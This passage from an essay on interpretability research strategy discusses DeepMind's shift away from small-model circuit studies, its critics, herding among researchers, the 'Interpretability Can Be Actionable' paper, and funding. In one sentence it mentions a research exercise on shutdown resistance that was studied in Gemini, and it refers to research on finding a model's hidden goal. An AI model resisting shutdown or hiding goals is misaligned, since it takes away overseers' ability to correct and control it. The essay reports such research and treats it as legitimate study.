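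The evidence so far suggests that methods developed on small models carry over to large ones fairly well, but particular circuits much less so. Nanda's team argues that work on models far from future systems matters mainly for the methods it validates. Given that argument, the team's low opinion of GPT-2 small seems stricter than necessary, at least for people testing a method. The argument is still a good reason to stop collecting explanations of what GPT-2 does, unless someone plans to use them to test something else.

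The sides also disagree about whether the field has too much basic science or too little. Nanda's team believes it has too much, because such work appeals to the kind of people who become researchers, though it admits this is "pretty hard to tell". Bau and the critic who brought up Newton seem to want more. In a discussion of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, one commenter defended interpretability as the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. But after seeing how many junior safety researchers had chosen interpretability projects, the commenter thought the topic was probably getting too much weight.

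Nobody has counted studies by their aim, so the existing figures are only indirect evidence. Most of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined proposed a new method, and a new method may neither improve safety nor explain how networks work. The field could therefore be short of both useful work and deep science, with most of its effort going into techniques that other researchers compare with one another. If so, DeepMind and its critics could both get more of the research they want without taking researchers from each other.

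### Who does the steering

Nanda wrote the most widely used library, a popular guide and the best-known problem list, all of which helped people study small models. He now leads the team that tells them to stop treating those models as the default. That could mean the field corrects itself well, or that researchers wait for a few people to change their minds before they change direction.

There are good reasons to hold the first view. Nanda published results that counted against methods he had worked on, and withdrew his recommendation of his own list. His team thanks Casper and others for making many of its points earlier, and both Casper and Bau commented on drafts of the strategy. All three had also co-written the 2025 review with Sharkey and others. One commenter thanked Nanda for explaining the change in public because most people "pivot quietly". Bau was able to criticise the strategy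 at the field's own workshop within days, which would have been difficult if the team had simply started working on other things.

The timing supports the second view. Casper had complained about toy tasks and weak comparisons more than two years before, yet tools that favoured GPT-2 kept spreading. Some of the delay was reasonable, because the best evidence against SAEs appeared only in 2025. But the commenter who thanked Nanda thought the outcome was foreseeable, and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, who founded the circuits approach. If people give an argument more weight when a famous researcher makes it, the field will be slow to correct mistakes that its famous researchers haven't yet recognised.

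The correction could also go too far. Nanda's team says that "the marginal researcher should probably move toward pragmatism", meaning that a few more people should switch, but everyone reads the same post, so too many could switch at once. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers do basic science and 20 do practical work, and the best division would be 60 and 40. If a quarter of the 80 switch, the field reaches the best division. If three-quarters switch, 20 people are left doing basic science, and the field is further from the best division than before.

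To guard against this, *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of AI safety research, advises people to choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. Its author, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks this would favour research that rewards long study over work that helps only if few people do it. The rule is a useful check on one's own reasoning, but it doesn't settle how a hundred people should divide themselves between two good options. For that, some of them need to know what the others are doing.

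Because of Nanda's influence on newcomers, they are more likely than established researchers to overcorrect. MATS fellows who join his groups learn his current views directly, and ARENA has already added an exercise on resistance to shutdown, which his team had studied in Gemini. But the tools no longer come mainly from him. Other people now maintain TransformerLens, and other teams built NNsight, circuit-tracer and interp-engine. Researchers who disagree with Nanda about what to study can still use good software, though they may get less help finding a first job.

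### Proposals to spread the effort

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* tries to redirect the field more broadly than DeepMind did, because its twelve authors come mostly from universities and don't limit the aim to safety. They call a study actionable if it changes someone's decision about something other than interpretability. They grade studies by how precisely the action is described and how well anyone has tested it. The IOI study ranks low on both, though they consider such groundwork essential. A study that extracted new ideas about chess from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters ranks near the top.

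The paper argues that incentives are a large part of the problem. A conference can accept a new method with no application, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". The paper calls for researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and to check that an intervention leaves a model's other abilities intact. It also asks them to name the people who could use a result, since a doctor and a model developer need very different explanations.

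There is little sign yet of what this has achieved. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them not actionable enough. The share might be higher in the field at large, since these papers were submitted to a workshop on that theme. But one strict reviewer was enough to put a paper in the count, and without a figure for a later year it is impossible to tell whether papers are becoming more actionable. The position paper cites other position papers as evidence that researchers are already changing course.

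Potts recommends deeper theory, studies of phenomena that people outside the field care about, more cases where interpretability improves a model, and less dependence on AI safety as the field's purpose. These changes would protect interpretability if its safety applications disappointed. They would also draw people away from questions such as how to find a model's hidden goal. Few researchers work on such questions, and companies have no obvious commercial reason to publish research on them.

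Funders could change the balance more directly, but they have published little that would show whether they do. Schmidt Sciences commissioned the 2025 review of open problems. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* has two authors supported by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and two supported by the US National Science Foundation. So at least one large safety funder pays for some of the field's internal critics, which doesn't fit the idea that grantmakers only keep the old programme going. These examples don't show where most of the money goes. A funder could help show this by publishing the models, methods and aims of the projects it supports and of those it turns down.

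Funding tools may achieve more than funding prizes or themed grants. In the earlier example of ten researchers, a tool for the neglected question did far more good than extra credit for answering it. Real tools can also be cheap. The maintainer of TransformerLens once asked donors for only $10,000 to rebuild part of it. A funder who wanted more outsiders to study reinforcement learning could pay for the training software and for computing time on large open-weight models, and let researchers decide how to use them.
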